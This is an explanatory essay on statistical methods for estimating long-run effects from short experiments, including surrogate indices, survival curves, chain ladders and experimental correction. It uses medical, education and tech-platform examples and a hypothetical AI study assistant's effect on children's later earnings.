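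Some failures of comparability don't bias the estimated effect. If everyone in 2054 earns $10,000 more than people with the same measures earn now, the error cancels because the extra money goes to both groups. The error doesn't cancel if the value of a skill changes. Suppose software does so much of the world's maths by 2054 that a unit of maths is worth $300 instead of $1,000. The measured gains would then be worth 0.2 × $300 + 0.1 × $500 = $110, less than half the estimate, even without the loss of persistence.

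Measuring persistence at 13 as well would account for the missing path. If the assistant lowers persistence by 0.4 units, and a unit is worth $1,000, the index gives $200 + $50 − $400 = −$150, which is correct. (This assumes that adding persistence leaves the other two weights unchanged, which wouldn't be quite true in real data.) But the older records must include the measure too, and schools in 1999 had little reason to record how long a child would struggle with a problem before asking a computer for help.

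### Why the two sets of data can't settle it

To find out whether the assistant affects earnings other than through the measures at 13, a researcher would need data on the assistant, those measures and earnings at 40 for the same children. The experiment has no data on earnings, and the older records have none on the assistant. Two worlds could be alike until 2027 even if the loss of persistence will cost children $400 a year in one and nothing in the other. The builders would have the same two sets of data in both worlds, so they could not work out from those data which world they were in. More generally, Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no consequences that can be tested with these two samples.

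Without surrogacy, if the outcome can take any value, the data can't rule out any effect, however large or small. To get a range, the builders have to assume a limit that doesn't come from the data. If they are confident that the assistant's effect through unmeasured paths is at most $400 a year in either direction, the true effect lies between about −$150 and $650. That range includes both losses and gains, so it doesn't settle whether to release the assistant.

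Athey and colleagues propose testing indices on experiments that have already run long enough to show the real outcome, since they don't claim that surrogacy is believable on its own in any given case. The indices that work would go into a public library, where each entry would list the smallest set of short-term measures that had reproduced the long-run effects of a certain kind of programme. One entry they offer is an index for job training, tested in California. A researcher with a new job-training programme could then use that index instead of arguing about surrogacy from scratch.

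This is a good answer to the impossibility result because it adds the data the two samples lack, but it helps less with something new. An entry on job training shows that certain measures captured the effects of past job training, and the clickbait example shows that an index that worked for one sort of exposure can fail for another. An entry on AI tutors would need a finished experiment on AI tutors. Until then, the builders can at least test their index on outcomes that arrive sooner. They could use measures at 13 to predict the assistant's effect on exam results at 16, then compare the prediction with the real results in 2030. If the index failed this test, they would know not to trust it for earnings. If it passed, they would have more reason to trust it, though it could still miss effects that matter only at work.

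### Half the effect, with great confidence

A medical example shows that surrogacy can fail badly even when the proxy and the outcome are the same measurement taken at different times. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, reanalysed a trial of 2,139 adults with HIV. One group received the drug zidovudine alone, and the others received one of three alternative treatments. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, per cubic millimetre of blood after 96 weeks. The proxy was the same count after 20 weeks.

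The trial recorded the later count for about 63% of the patients, so Liu and colleagues could estimate the effect with and without assuming surrogacy.

| Method | Estimated gain in CD4 cells at 96 weeks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the 20-week count | 61.99 | 9.60 |
| Using the 20-week count, without assuming surrogacy | 62.08 | 9.21 |
| Assuming that the 20-week count is a surrogate | 31.49 | 3.87 |

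The surrogacy assumption cut the standard error by more than half, but it also halved the estimate. The 95% range around the lower estimate runs from about 24 to 39, so anyone who had only that analysis would have been confident of a figure far below what the actual outcomes support. Using the early count only to help fill in for the missing patients was safe but barely improved the precision.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the reason. Among patients with the same background and the same count at 20 weeks, those on the alternative treatments had about 37 more cells at 96 weeks, so the treatments evidently kept working in ways that the early count didn't reflect. Liu and colleagues put their estimates of this remaining difference into a bias formula, which predicted that the surrogacy method's result would be 31 cells too low, almost exactly the error they had found. This explanation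 depends on their statistical models.

One proposed compromise is for researchers who don't know whether surrogacy holds. The procedure starts with the estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and may mix in some of the estimate that does. It penalizes the mixture if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, and credits it for being less noisy. In the HIV trial, the surrogacy estimate got a weight of only 8%, and the result was 59.64 cells. The procedure avoided the large error but gained no precision, since its range of uncertainty was slightly wider than that of the estimate without surrogacy.

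In simulations where surrogacy was true, the procedure captured much of the extra precision. It did worst when surrogacy was moderately wrong. With 1,000 people, the procedure couldn't always detect the violation, and its stated ranges missed the true effect too often. With 20,000 people, this problem disappeared. This matters because a carefully chosen proxy is perhaps most likely to be moderately wrong. The procedure also needs the real outcome for some of the people in the experiment, so the study assistant's builders couldn't apply it to earnings at 40 until 2054.

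### Each trial as a single point

Medical researchers can check a proxy without relying on Prentice's condition. They collect many finished trials that recorded both the proxy and the outcome, and test whether the treatments that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more.

Suppose that ten tutoring programmes had each run a randomised trial and followed the children to 40. A statistician could draw each trial as one point on a graph, with its effect on maths at 13 along the bottom and its effect on earnings up the side. If the points lay close to a straight line, the builders could find their assistant's maths gain along the bottom and read off the likely effect on earnings. The line might be

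effect on earnings = −$100 + $1,000 × effect on maths

in which case an assistant that raised maths by 0.2 units would probably add $100 a year. The −$100 would be a warning. It would suggest that tutoring tends to do some harm by another path, and that a programme has to raise maths by more than 0.1 units before children come out ahead.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between children's scores and their later pay. Each point comes from random assignment, so rich parents can't produce the pattern by raising both the scores and the earnings of their own children. A school that leaked its exam questions would appear as a point with a large effect on scores and none on earnings. The heart drugs show why the difference matters, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die, but that correlation didn't predict what would happen when a drug removed the beats.

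But each trial, however large, adds only one point, and the line is useful only if the new treatment resembles the old ones. Medicine can sometimes supply enough similar trials because many companies test similar drugs against the same disease, and the outcome may arrive within a few years. Regulators sometimes approve a drug without a clear line, however. Liu and colleagues mention aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval in the United States because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, although two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

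Education has far fewer finished trials, and the noise in earnings would make each trial's result imprecise. If each trial had to be able to detect a 1% effect, the ten tutoring trials would need more than 3 million children in total. The few long studies also don't seem to follow one pattern. In Tennessee alone, early test gains were followed by higher pay in one study and worse school results in another. Those programmes and outcomes differ too much for a fair comparison, but so far the builders have little reason to think that a given gain in test scores corresponds to a fixed gain in later earnings.

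## How can a life-long effect be estimated from people followed for only part of their lives?

The builders could look at careers that have begun but are far from over, instead of relying on test scores at 13. Suppose schools had tried early versions of the assistant in 2011, 2016 and 2021, each time with 1,000 children aged 12. Those children are now 27, 22 and 17. To keep the sums simple, suppose the builders just count how many of them have started a business so far. In the table, a year in brackets shows when a missing figure will be available.

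| Cohort | Started a business by 17 (5 years on) | By 22 (10 years on) | By 27 (15 years on) | By 40 (28 years on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, began in 2011 | 4% | 8% | 12% | (2039) |
| B, began in 2016 | 5% | 9% | (2031) | (2044) |
| C, began in 2021 | 6% | (2031) | (2036) | (2049) |

All three are partial cohorts. The lower right corner is empty, and the newest version, which the builders most want to judge, has the most gaps in its row.

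### Records that stop too early

Most of these 3,000 people have no business yet, but many may still start one. Their records stop before anyone can find out, which is the same censoring that hid college graduation among the youngest Boston children. If the builders count every such record as a "no", they find 270 founders among 3,000 people, or 9%. That estimate is too low for age 27, because the 17-year-olds have had little time to start a business. If the builders use only cohort A, they get 12%, but they discard two-thirds of the people, including everyone who used a recent version.

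The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. It includes each person for as long as their record lasts.

| Years since starting | Cohorts with records | People with no business at the start of the period | Number who start one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | A, B and C | 3,000 | 150 | 5.0% |
| 5 to 10 | A and B | 1,910 | 80 | 4.2% |
| 10 to 15 | A | 920 | 40 | 4.3% |

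The chance of getting through all three periods without starting a business is 0.950 × 0.958 × 0.957, or about 0.871, so an estimated 12.9% will have started one by 27. The full method recalculates at every event instead of every five years. Statisticians call the result a survival curve because they first used it for deaths, but it works for any event that happens to a person at most once.

The method assumes that people whose records have stopped will go on to start businesses at the same rate as people whose records continue. This is fairly safe when a record stops only because it has reached the present, 2026, but less safe when people drop out for their own reasons. For example, if future founders are unusually likely to move abroad, those who move will leave the records before they start a business, and the estimated share of founders will be too low.

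### Why more data can't separate age from the times

The method also assumes that the three cohorts are alike, but the first column of the table suggests they may not be. By age 17, 4% of cohort A had started a business, compared with 5% of B and 6% of C. Perhaps the later versions of the assistant were better, the later children were more enterprising, or it was easier for anyone to start a business in 2026 than in 2016.

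Demographers call this the *age-period-cohort problem*. It arises because a person's age is always the current year minus the birth year, so no one can change one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Earnings show the difficulty more clearly. Suppose that in any one year, people earn $1,000 more for each year older they are, and that people of any given age earn $500 more than people of that age did a year earlier. Two explanations fit these figures perfectly:

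- Each year of age adds $1,000, and each calendar year adds $500 to everybody's pay.
- Each year of age adds $1,500, each later year of birth adds $500, and the calendar year adds nothing.

One can add any amount k to the yearly trend for age, subtract k from the trend for calendar years and add k to the trend for birth years. Every prediction stays the same, because k × (age − year + birth year) is zero. A larger sample therefore can't separate the three trends.

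If all the trends continue, both explanations predict that cohort A's earnings will rise by $19,500 between ages 27 and 40. But if general wage growth stops in 2027, the first explanation predicts a rise of only about $13,000. The second still predicts $19,500, because under that explanation there was no general wage growth. The builders have to choose between the explanations using evidence from outside the table, or guess.

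Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. A recession shows up in the same year for people of every age, so researchers can tell it apart from an effect of age. Random assignment also helps, because the treated and control children are the same ages and live through the same years. It doesn't help if the size of the effect depends on when the children lived.

### How insurers fill in the corner

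Insurance companies deal with a triangle like this every year. People who had accidents in 2024 will still be making claims in 2030, and the company has to set money aside for those claims now. Its actuaries often use the *chain ladder*, which measures how much older cohorts' total claims grew from one column to the next and applies the same growth to the younger cohorts.

With equal cohorts, the sum for the builders' table takes four steps.

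1. From year 5 to year 10, cohorts A and B together grew from 4 + 5 to 8 + 9, a factor of 17/9, or about 1.89.
2. From year 10 to year 15, only A has figures. It grew from 8 to 12, a factor of 1.5.
3. B stands at 9% after ten years, so its projection for year 15 is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5%.
4. C stands at 6% after five years, so its projection is 6 × 17/9 × 1.5 = 17%.

The projection for C depends heavily on the decision to multiply. A survival calculation for the same cohort would keep its 6% and then add new founders at the rates seen in A and B, which gives 13.9%. The chain ladder increases C's later founding in proportion to its early lead, whereas the survival calculation counts that lead only as a few extra early founders. Both methods are reasonable, and the builders won't know which was closer until 2036.

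An insurer with thirty years of claims has many finished cohorts behind each factor. Here the 1.5 comes from a single cohort, and if A happened to reach 22 just before a boom, the error passes to both of the others. The ladder also stops at 27, because no cohort has gone further. To reach 40, the builders would have to borrow a growth factor from people who never used the assistant. (Insurers do something similar for very late claims.)

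### When the exposure only brings things forward

The chain ladder projects treatment effects much less accurately than it projects totals. Suppose that after five years, 6% of the children with the assistant have started a business, compared with 4% of a randomly chosen control group. In cohort A the share tripled between year 5 and year 15, so the builders triple both figures and project 18% and 12% for year 15. They conclude that the assistant creates six extra founders for every hundred children.

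But perhaps the assistant only led people to start businesses sooner when they would have started them anyway. Then both groups end at 12%, and the true effect by year 15 is zero. The right factor for the treated group was 2, not 3, but the builders could learn that only by following treated people for the fifteen years they were trying not to wait.

Something like this may have happened on a small scale in Boston, where the estimated effect of preschool on college attendance shrank once researchers counted students who started college late. A delayed effect causes the opposite mistake. Moving to Opportunity had no visible effect on young movers' earnings before they were 22, so multiplying the early effect by a growth factor would have predicted no later gains, but clear gains appeared a few years later.

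Measuring the treated group again later is a partial safeguard. If the figures after ten years are 9% and 8%, the treated group's lead has shrunk from 50% more founders to 12.5% more, and the builders should suspect that the treatment changed when people became founders. With only the five-year figures, they can't tell whether the treatment produced a lasting gain or just made people become founders sooner.

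### A short experiment to correct a long record

So far the control group has been chosen at random. More likely, nobody randomised anything in 2011, and the builders have records to age 27 of children who used the assistant and children who didn't. The users earn $3,000 more, but their families were richer. In 2026 the builders run a randomised experiment, and by 2027 its only results are test scores at age 13.

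*Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) shows how to use an experiment to correct for bias in older records. Unlike a surrogate index, the method needs older records that include who had the exposure. Suppose the users of 2011 scored 0.3 units higher at 13 than non-users, but the experiment shows that the assistant adds only 0.1. The other 0.2 must have been a head start. If each unit of head start is associated with $10,000 more pay at 27, the head start accounts for $2,000 of the $3,000 difference in pay, and the assistant for $1,000.

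Their real example studied class size, using Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee with 6,027 pupils and scores up to third grade. The long records came from New York's schools, with third-grade scores for about 1.1 million pupils and eighth-grade scores for about half a million. All the figures below are adjusted for sex, ethnicity and free school lunches.

| Difference between small and ordinary classes | Third-grade score | Eighth-grade score |
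|---|---|---|
| Tennessee experiment | +0.157 | Not in the data used |
| New York records | −0.048 | −0.074 |
| New York, after correction | | +0.061 |

Pupils in New York's small classes scored lower than others, probably because New York tended to put struggling pupils in small classes and not because small classes harm children. If a small class really adds 0.157, as it did in Tennessee, then pupils who score 0.048 below the others despite being in one must have started 0.205 behind. In New York, each unit of this hidden difference goes with 0.640 units in eighth grade, so the gap should be about 0.131 by then. Adding that to the observed eighth-grade difference of −0.074 gives an effect of roughly +0.057. Athey and colleagues apply the correction pupil by pupil and get 0.061, with a standard error of 0.018.

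The New York records also allow a check that is impossible with the data behind a surrogate index. If third-grade scores were a surrogate, pupils with the same score and background would do equally well in eighth grade, on average, whether or not they had been in a small class. But the small-class pupils did worse by 0.039. A forecast from third-grade scores alone would have put the eighth-grade gain at about 0.10 instead of 0.06. Gains from small classes may fade faster than ordinary differences between pupils do. Or small-class pupils may have had further disadvantages that third-grade scores don't reflect, in which case the correction is wrong too.

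The assumption that excludes this second possibility is called *latent unconfoundedness*:

W ⊥ Y(w) | X, S(w)

where W is the type of class a pupil had, X is background, and S(w) and Y(w) are the third- and eighth-grade scores the pupil would get in a class of type w. Take New York pupils of the same background who would all get the same third-grade score if they were in a small class. Knowing which of them really had one must then be no help in predicting the eighth-grade scores they would get after a small class. Put less formally, whatever hidden differences distort the eighth-grade comparison must show up fully in third grade.

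The method also works only if Tennessee's children are a fair guide to New York's, after adjusting for background. Small classes might help in one place and do harm in the other, which would explain the first column of the table without any appeal to struggling pupils. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show which explanation is right. They trust the experiment, as most people probably would in this case.

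A later version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), estimates that cutting third-grade classes by a quarter raises high school graduation by 0.7 percentage points. Ordinary statistical controls barely changed the misleading estimates from the school records, but the experimental correction brought the test-score results into line with Tennessee's. Athey, Chetty and Imbens also point out that latent unconfoundedness is a weaker assumption than the ones behind surrogate methods. However, the correction has stricter data requirements, because the exposure must have been recorded years ago.

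### What if the hidden difference grows?

Latent unconfoundedness looks doubtful for the study assistant. Rich parents may raise a child's maths score at 13 only slightly but raise her earnings at 27 a great deal, by paying for university or finding her a first job. The builders would detect only the small head start in maths from the experiment, and would wrongly attribute the rest of the parents' effect on earnings to the assistant.

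*What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) uses a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US job-training programme, to build deliberately biased artificial records in which a person's chance of entering the programme depends on what she would earn in the third year if offered a place. The chance rises with those future earnings under one rule and falls under another. Comparing people with the same background and the same early results gives a biased answer, because the early results don't contain everything that decided who joined.

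One response is to try a different assumption and see how much the estimate changes. Under latent unconfoundedness, the New York pupils' hidden handicap shrank from 0.205 to about 0.131 by eighth grade. If it had stayed at 0.205, the corrected effect would be about +0.131, twice the published figure. *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation* (2024) uses the same class-size data to show how estimates from two such assumptions can serve as a lower and an upper bound. Reporting both bounds is more honest than reporting a single number. But assuming that the handicap stays the same size only makes sense when both outcomes are on the same scale, as two test scores are, so the assumption can't be used to compare a test score at 13 with a dollar amount at 27.

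Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, try to measure the hidden cause, such as innate ability or family support, which can directly affect who gets the treatment, the early results and the final outcome. Their method needs early results from three successive periods, say test scores at 13, 14 and 15. Suppose a child's score at 13 affects her later scores and earnings only through her score at 14. Then two children with the same background and the same score at 14 should do equally well at 15, whatever they scored at 13. If the one who scored higher at 13 also tends to do better at 15, something hidden and lasting must be helping her at both ages. The scores at 13 and 15 therefore serve as two indirect measures of unrecorded family support, and the experiment shows how the treatment changes the scores.

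In symbols, with U for the hidden cause and a for the exposure, the assumption is

(Y(a), S₃(a)) ⊥ S₁(a) | S₂(a), U, X

In a test that combined real job-training data with partly artificial records, the method's estimates of the effect on employment had smaller errors than those of methods that ignore lasting hidden causes. The method still fails if the hidden cause barely affects the early scores. The assumption about the order of events is also stronger than it sounds, because Project STAR's early gains faded on later tests but reappeared in adult earnings, so early gains can evidently affect adult life in ways those tests don't measure.

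Chen and Ritzwoller (2023), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, studied how to reduce noise rather than bias. They calculated the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve in large samples, both for a surrogate index and for records that show the exposure, and built estimators that reach it. The estimators need intermediate forecasts, such as the expected long-run outcome for each kind of person and the probability that such a person was exposed. A system's builders would probably use machine learning to make these forecasts. The estimators combine them so that small errors nearly cancel. In simulations based on an anti-poverty programme, this made the estimates substantially more accurate than those from simpler formulas.

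They also warn that both sets of data must contain treated and untreated people of every kind, which gets harder with each extra background fact or test score recorded.

### Borrowing the second half of a life

Researchers can use data from older people to estimate outcomes at ages that no participant has reached yet. *Quantifying the Life-Cycle Benefits of an Influential Early-Childhood Program* (Garcia, Heckman and colleagues, 2020) did this on a large scale for the Carolina Abecedarian Project and the nearly identical Carolina Approach to Responsive Education. Both programmes began in the 1970s, assigned children at random, and cared for the treated children from eight weeks old to age five.

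| Part of the life | Source |
|---|---|
| Birth to about 35 | The participants' own records, including schooling, earnings, crime and health |
| About 35 onwards | Forecasts based on older people in surveys, who were never in either programme |

The forecasts rely on measurements that both sources share. The researchers take facts about a participant in early adulthood, such as schooling, earnings and health examination results, and use the surveys to estimate what usually happens later to similar people. For health, a simulation starts from each participant's examination results and predicts chronic diseases later in life. The researchers adjust for differences between generations, put a money value on each projected life, and compare the treated group with the control group.

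The programme returned an estimated $7.30 for every dollar it cost (standard error $1.84). The estimated rate of return was 13.7% a year (standard error 3 percentage points). These standard errors include uncertainty in the forecasts as well as chance in the experiment. The 95% range for the benefit per dollar is about $3.70 to $10.90.

The rate of return depends much less on the estimates for participants' later years than the figure for benefits per dollar does. A rate of return is the interest rate at which the benefits exactly repay the cost. At 13.7% a year, a dollar that arrives after 40 years is worth less than a cent today, so the 13.7% comes mostly from early benefits, including the extra earnings of parents who had free childcare. Benefits per dollar are usually calculated at a much lower interest rate. At 3%, the same distant dollar is worth about 31 cents, so a mistake about the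 participants' fifties and sixties would change the result far more.

Garcia and colleagues tested three conditions that the forecasts depend on. First, the surveys must contain people similar enough to the participants. Second, no unmeasured factor may affect both the early-adult facts and the later outcomes. Third, a given set of facts at 35 must lead to the same later life whether or not a person was in the programme, which is close to requiring that those facts be a surrogate for all later outcomes. This third condition is easier to believe at 35 than at 13, because by 35 most people have finished their education and settled into some kind of work.

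In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, the researchers criticise other economists who apply surrogate methods mechanically and ignore how experimental participants differ from the people in the comparison data. This is a fair criticism of careless work, but their own forecasts have the same problem. To adjust for generations, they must decide how the future will differ from the past, and the data can't settle that because of the age-period-cohort problem.

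For the study assistant, the builders would have data on cohort A's careers up to age 27 and would estimate the years from 27 to 40 using the careers of older people. People who are 40 now were 27 in 2013, so the forecast would assume that a career between 2026 and 2039 unfolds like one between 2013 and 2026. That is a strong assumption about the value of skills that an AI tutor teaches, because AI is changing office work quickly.

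### When the exposure doesn't stop

So far we have assumed that the study assistant is a one-year programme, like a year of preschool. But a child who starts using a real assistant at 12 might use it every day until she is 18 or 80. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023) argue in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that surrogate methods can't reasonably be expected to work in such cases. A measurement after one year can at best capture the effect of that year's use, and later use affects the outcome directly, after the measurement has been taken.

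An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose every child can work alone at the start. Each year, 5% of the children who can work alone come to rely on help if they don't have the assistant, compared with 10% if they do. In both groups, 20% of those who rely on help recover each year.

| Use of the assistant | Rely on help after 1 year | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.4% |
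| First year only | 10% | 17.6% |
| Every year | 10% | 29.4% |

After a year, the children in the bottom two rows are identical. An index built from older pupils, who had no assistant, would predict the middle row's effect for all of them, about 1 percentage point by age 18. But for children who keep using the assistant, the effect is 13 points.

Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how children change from one year to the next, then apply those changes repeatedly. The builders would record each child's *state*, meaning whatever matters about her at the moment, and estimate how the assistant changes her chances of moving from one state to another. Applying those chances to the starting group predicts the children's states in the second year, applying them again predicts the third, and so on. The calculation comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses recorded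 experience to estimate how a policy would perform if it ran for longer. Their version combines two components to protect the estimate against errors in one of them, and gives a range of uncertainty.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) name the two assumptions behind this in *Many Hands Make Light Work*. The *Markov property* requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future, so a child who has relied on help for five years must be as likely to recover as one who began last month. *Stationarity* requires the chances of moving from one state to another to stay the same over time. This assumption would fail if children used the assistant eagerly in the first term and then lost interest. It would also fail if a new version replaced the assistant, and AI companies now replace their models within months. The experiment must also include children who already rely on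 help, because otherwise it can't measure how often they recover while using the assistant.

Small mistakes grow as the steps repeat. If the builders estimate the yearly rate of coming to rely on help as 11% when it is really 10%, they project an effect of about 15 points after six years instead of 13. The chain of yearly steps also has to reach the outcome the builders care about. It can describe a child's habits up to 18, but extending it to earnings at 40 requires states for university, jobs and promotions, and a one-year experiment on 12-year-olds provides no data on those.

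Hartog and colleagues instead learn from experiments that have already finished. They had daily results from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, where many kinds of experiment keep exposing customers to a change after the first few weeks. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, their method finds the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar path and fits a line to their later effects. Because the method predicts later effects from earlier ones, the surrogacy assumption doesn't have to hold for individual customers. The approach also suited DoorDash's data, because the effects of most experiments varied less from day to day than customers' ordinary behaviour did.

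However, each finished experiment counts as only one observation, so many are needed, and the new experiment has to resemble some of them. A company that runs hundreds of two-month experiments can meet those conditions, but nobody has finished even one 28-year experiment on an AI tutor.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | Incomplete records of when an event happened | People whose records stop would have gone on like the rest |
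| Chain ladder | Several cohorts, at least one followed to the end | Later cohorts and treated groups grow by the same factors as earlier ones |
| Surrogate index | A short experiment, and long records that needn't show the exposure | The short-term measures carry the whole effect |
| Experimental correction (Athey and colleagues) | A short experiment, and long records that show who was exposed | Hidden differences show up fully in the short-term measure |
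| Three successive measures (Imbens and colleagues) | The same, with short-term results from three periods | Earliest results matter later only through the middle ones |
| Stitched life histories (Garcia and colleagues) | An experiment followed into adulthood, and surveys of older people | Participants' later lives will resemble those of similar older people |
| Step-by-step projection (Tran and colleagues) | A short experiment with repeated measurements | The current state is all that matters, and the steps don't change |
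| Past experiments (Hartog and colleagues) | Many finished experiments | The new experiment resembles some of them |

The builders would probably have to combine methods. To estimate the effect of a single year's use, they could correct cohort A's earnings at 27 with the 2026 experiment, which gave a gain of $1,000, and then use older people's records to estimate the gain at 40. If differences in pay typically grow by half between those ages, the estimate is $1,500 a year. But suppose the users' head start was worth $2,500 at 27 instead of $2,000, because the test at 13 missed some of what rich parents do. The true gain is then $500 at 27 and, with the same growth, $750 at 40. The second step increases the error from $500 to $750, and the builders would find out in 2039 at the earliest.

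## How accurate are the estimates when the real outcome arrives?

Some forecasts of long-run effects are old enough for researchers to compare them with what really happened. Researchers can score such a forecast by whether it led to the right decision or by how close it came to the true size of the effect. Suppose the builders predict that the study assistant adds $1,500 a year to earnings at 40, and the true figure turns out to be $750. If the assistant is cheap, they were right to release it, even though their forecast was twice the true figure. The first score may be enough for a company that only has to choose between launching a change and dropping it. Training also requires accurate effect sizes, because a gain in maths has to be weighed against a loss of persistence.

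### Two weeks against two months

Online platforms can run these comparisons quickly because they experiment all the time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities at a one-day workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. An experiment typically lasts three days to three months, and a 2019 survey of 13 organisations found that most last two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or longer.

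The largest published comparison uses 200 experiments on the algorithms that personalise Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to forecast the 63-day effect of each of the 1,098 altered versions tested. Their simple surrogate index predicted a user's average on a measure over the whole period from its daily values in those 14 days. On average the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. If Netflix launched every version with a positive and statistically significant effect, the forecasts and the full 63 days of data would lead to the same decision about 95% of the time.

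That sounds better than it is, because most versions don't deserve a launch. Of the versions that the forecast favoured, 79% also qualified on two months of data. Of those that qualified on two months of data, the forecast picked out only 65%. Taken together, the three percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 versions:

| | Launch on two-month data | Don't launch on two-month data |
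|---|---|---|
| Launch on two-week forecast | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch on two-week forecast | 34 | 887 |

A manager who never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month data about 90% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues also apply the 95% to verdicts of statistical significance in general, but their other figures don't seem to allow this. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, compared with 86.5% of the forecasts, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.)

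Still, the mistakes were mild. The forecast never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at two months. Netflix could also make up for the launches it missed by trying more ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need about 53% more experiments to get the same total gain, and the shorter cycle allows up to four times as many. This reasoning works well for a company with plenty of ideas, as long as extra experiments cost little and their gains add up.

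The test was also fairly easy. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so more than a fifth of the outcome was already known when the forecast was made, and unusually good results in those days would have raised both the forecast and the average. Agreement on launches also doesn't show that the index's assumptions hold. Hartog and colleagues present evidence from DoorDash's experiments that both surrogacy and comparability fail there.

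### Twenty-one months of extra advertisements

Between 2014 and 2016, the music service Pandora randomly assigned its listeners to hear more or fewer advertisements and kept each person in the same group for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million people. By the final month, each extra advertisement per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%.

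The effect of more advertisements on Pandora listening took 12 to 15 months to level off. A one-month experiment would have shown the right direction but only about a third of the size. The direction was predictable, but Pandora needed the size to weigh the loss of listeners against advertising revenue. Most of the decline came from people who listened on fewer days or gave up Pandora altogether, and such habits probably change slowly. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took more than a year to settle but subscriptions took less than six months.

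Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They applied the standard statistical methods to the 18 million people in the control group, who had heard different numbers of advertisements for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Change in listening for each extra advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| The experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer advertisements | −3.5% |
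| The same, with controls for earlier listening, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand across cities and age groups | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

(The last method covers only people who were already listening before the experiment began. For them the experiment gave −2.3%.)

The more careful methods did worse than the crude one. Goli and colleagues suspect this is partly because Pandora limits how often one person can hear the same advertisement. Someone who listens all day uses up the advertisements meant for her, so she hears fewer per hour. The statistical methods wrongly count this effect of listening on advertisements as an effect of advertisements on listening.

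The methods got the direction of the effect on subscriptions wrong. In the experiment, each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of people who paid for Pandora's ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points. The observational data, in which nobody randomised the exposure, suggested a fall. The wrong answer was plausible, because people annoyed by advertisements might never like Pandora enough to pay for it.

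The simple comparison covered 18 million people and was very precise, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but it was still wrong by more than half. The study assistant's builders would run the same risk if they compared heavy users with light ones, since struggling children may ask for more help.

### How often does the direction change?

Pandora's early estimate was too small but had the right sign. Most participants in the industry workshop thought that effects rarely switch from good to bad or back. Microsoft researchers once looked for an experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find one.

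The size of an effect is much less stable. When Pinterest introduced a badge feature, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. That effect shrank to about a third of its early size while Pandora's tripled, so no single adjustment would correct both estimates. Workshop participants said that on social media, a change in how posts are ranked can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as Google found for advertising, a one-week experiment would capture only about 15% of it.

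Sigerson and colleagues list three kinds of change that are more likely to reverse: changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. The content quality cases are the best documented.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | They spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more |
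| Facebook ranked posts for a random group with fewer quality rules | After a month, activity was higher on most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was up |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually came back less often |

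YouTube measured its later gain against a randomly chosen holdout group that kept the old ranking. In Facebook's ranking experiment, most of the difference came from switching off the rules against clickbait and pages full of ads.

In all four cases, the worse product had the better early numbers. The study assistant's choice between giving a hint and giving the full answer looks similar, because a pupil who gets the answer finishes her homework sooner and may well come back for more. So the finding that reversals are generally rare is least reassuring for this choice, which is the most important one here.

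It's also hard to say how rare reversals are. The participants think published examples make them look more common than they are, because a reversal makes a better story than an effect that persists. That seems likely, but an experiment that ends after two weeks can't reveal a reversal in month six, and teams tend to stop experiments early when the first results look very bad, which may hide some slow successes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The participants have seen far more experiments than anyone outside the group, but outsiders can't check most of what they saw.

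### Simple forecasts and elaborate ones

The workshop participants broadly agreed that it is hard to find a better predictor of an outcome than its own early value. If a company wants to know how a change will affect daily use in six months, the effect on daily use this week is often as good a guide as an index built from dozens of measures, and it is much easier to explain. The participants mostly judged this by whether the early and later effects led to the same decision, which is an easier test than whether the early effect gave the right size for the later one. They made exceptions for new products and for rare events such as travel bookings. Earnings at age 40 are an extreme exception because they have no early value at age 13.

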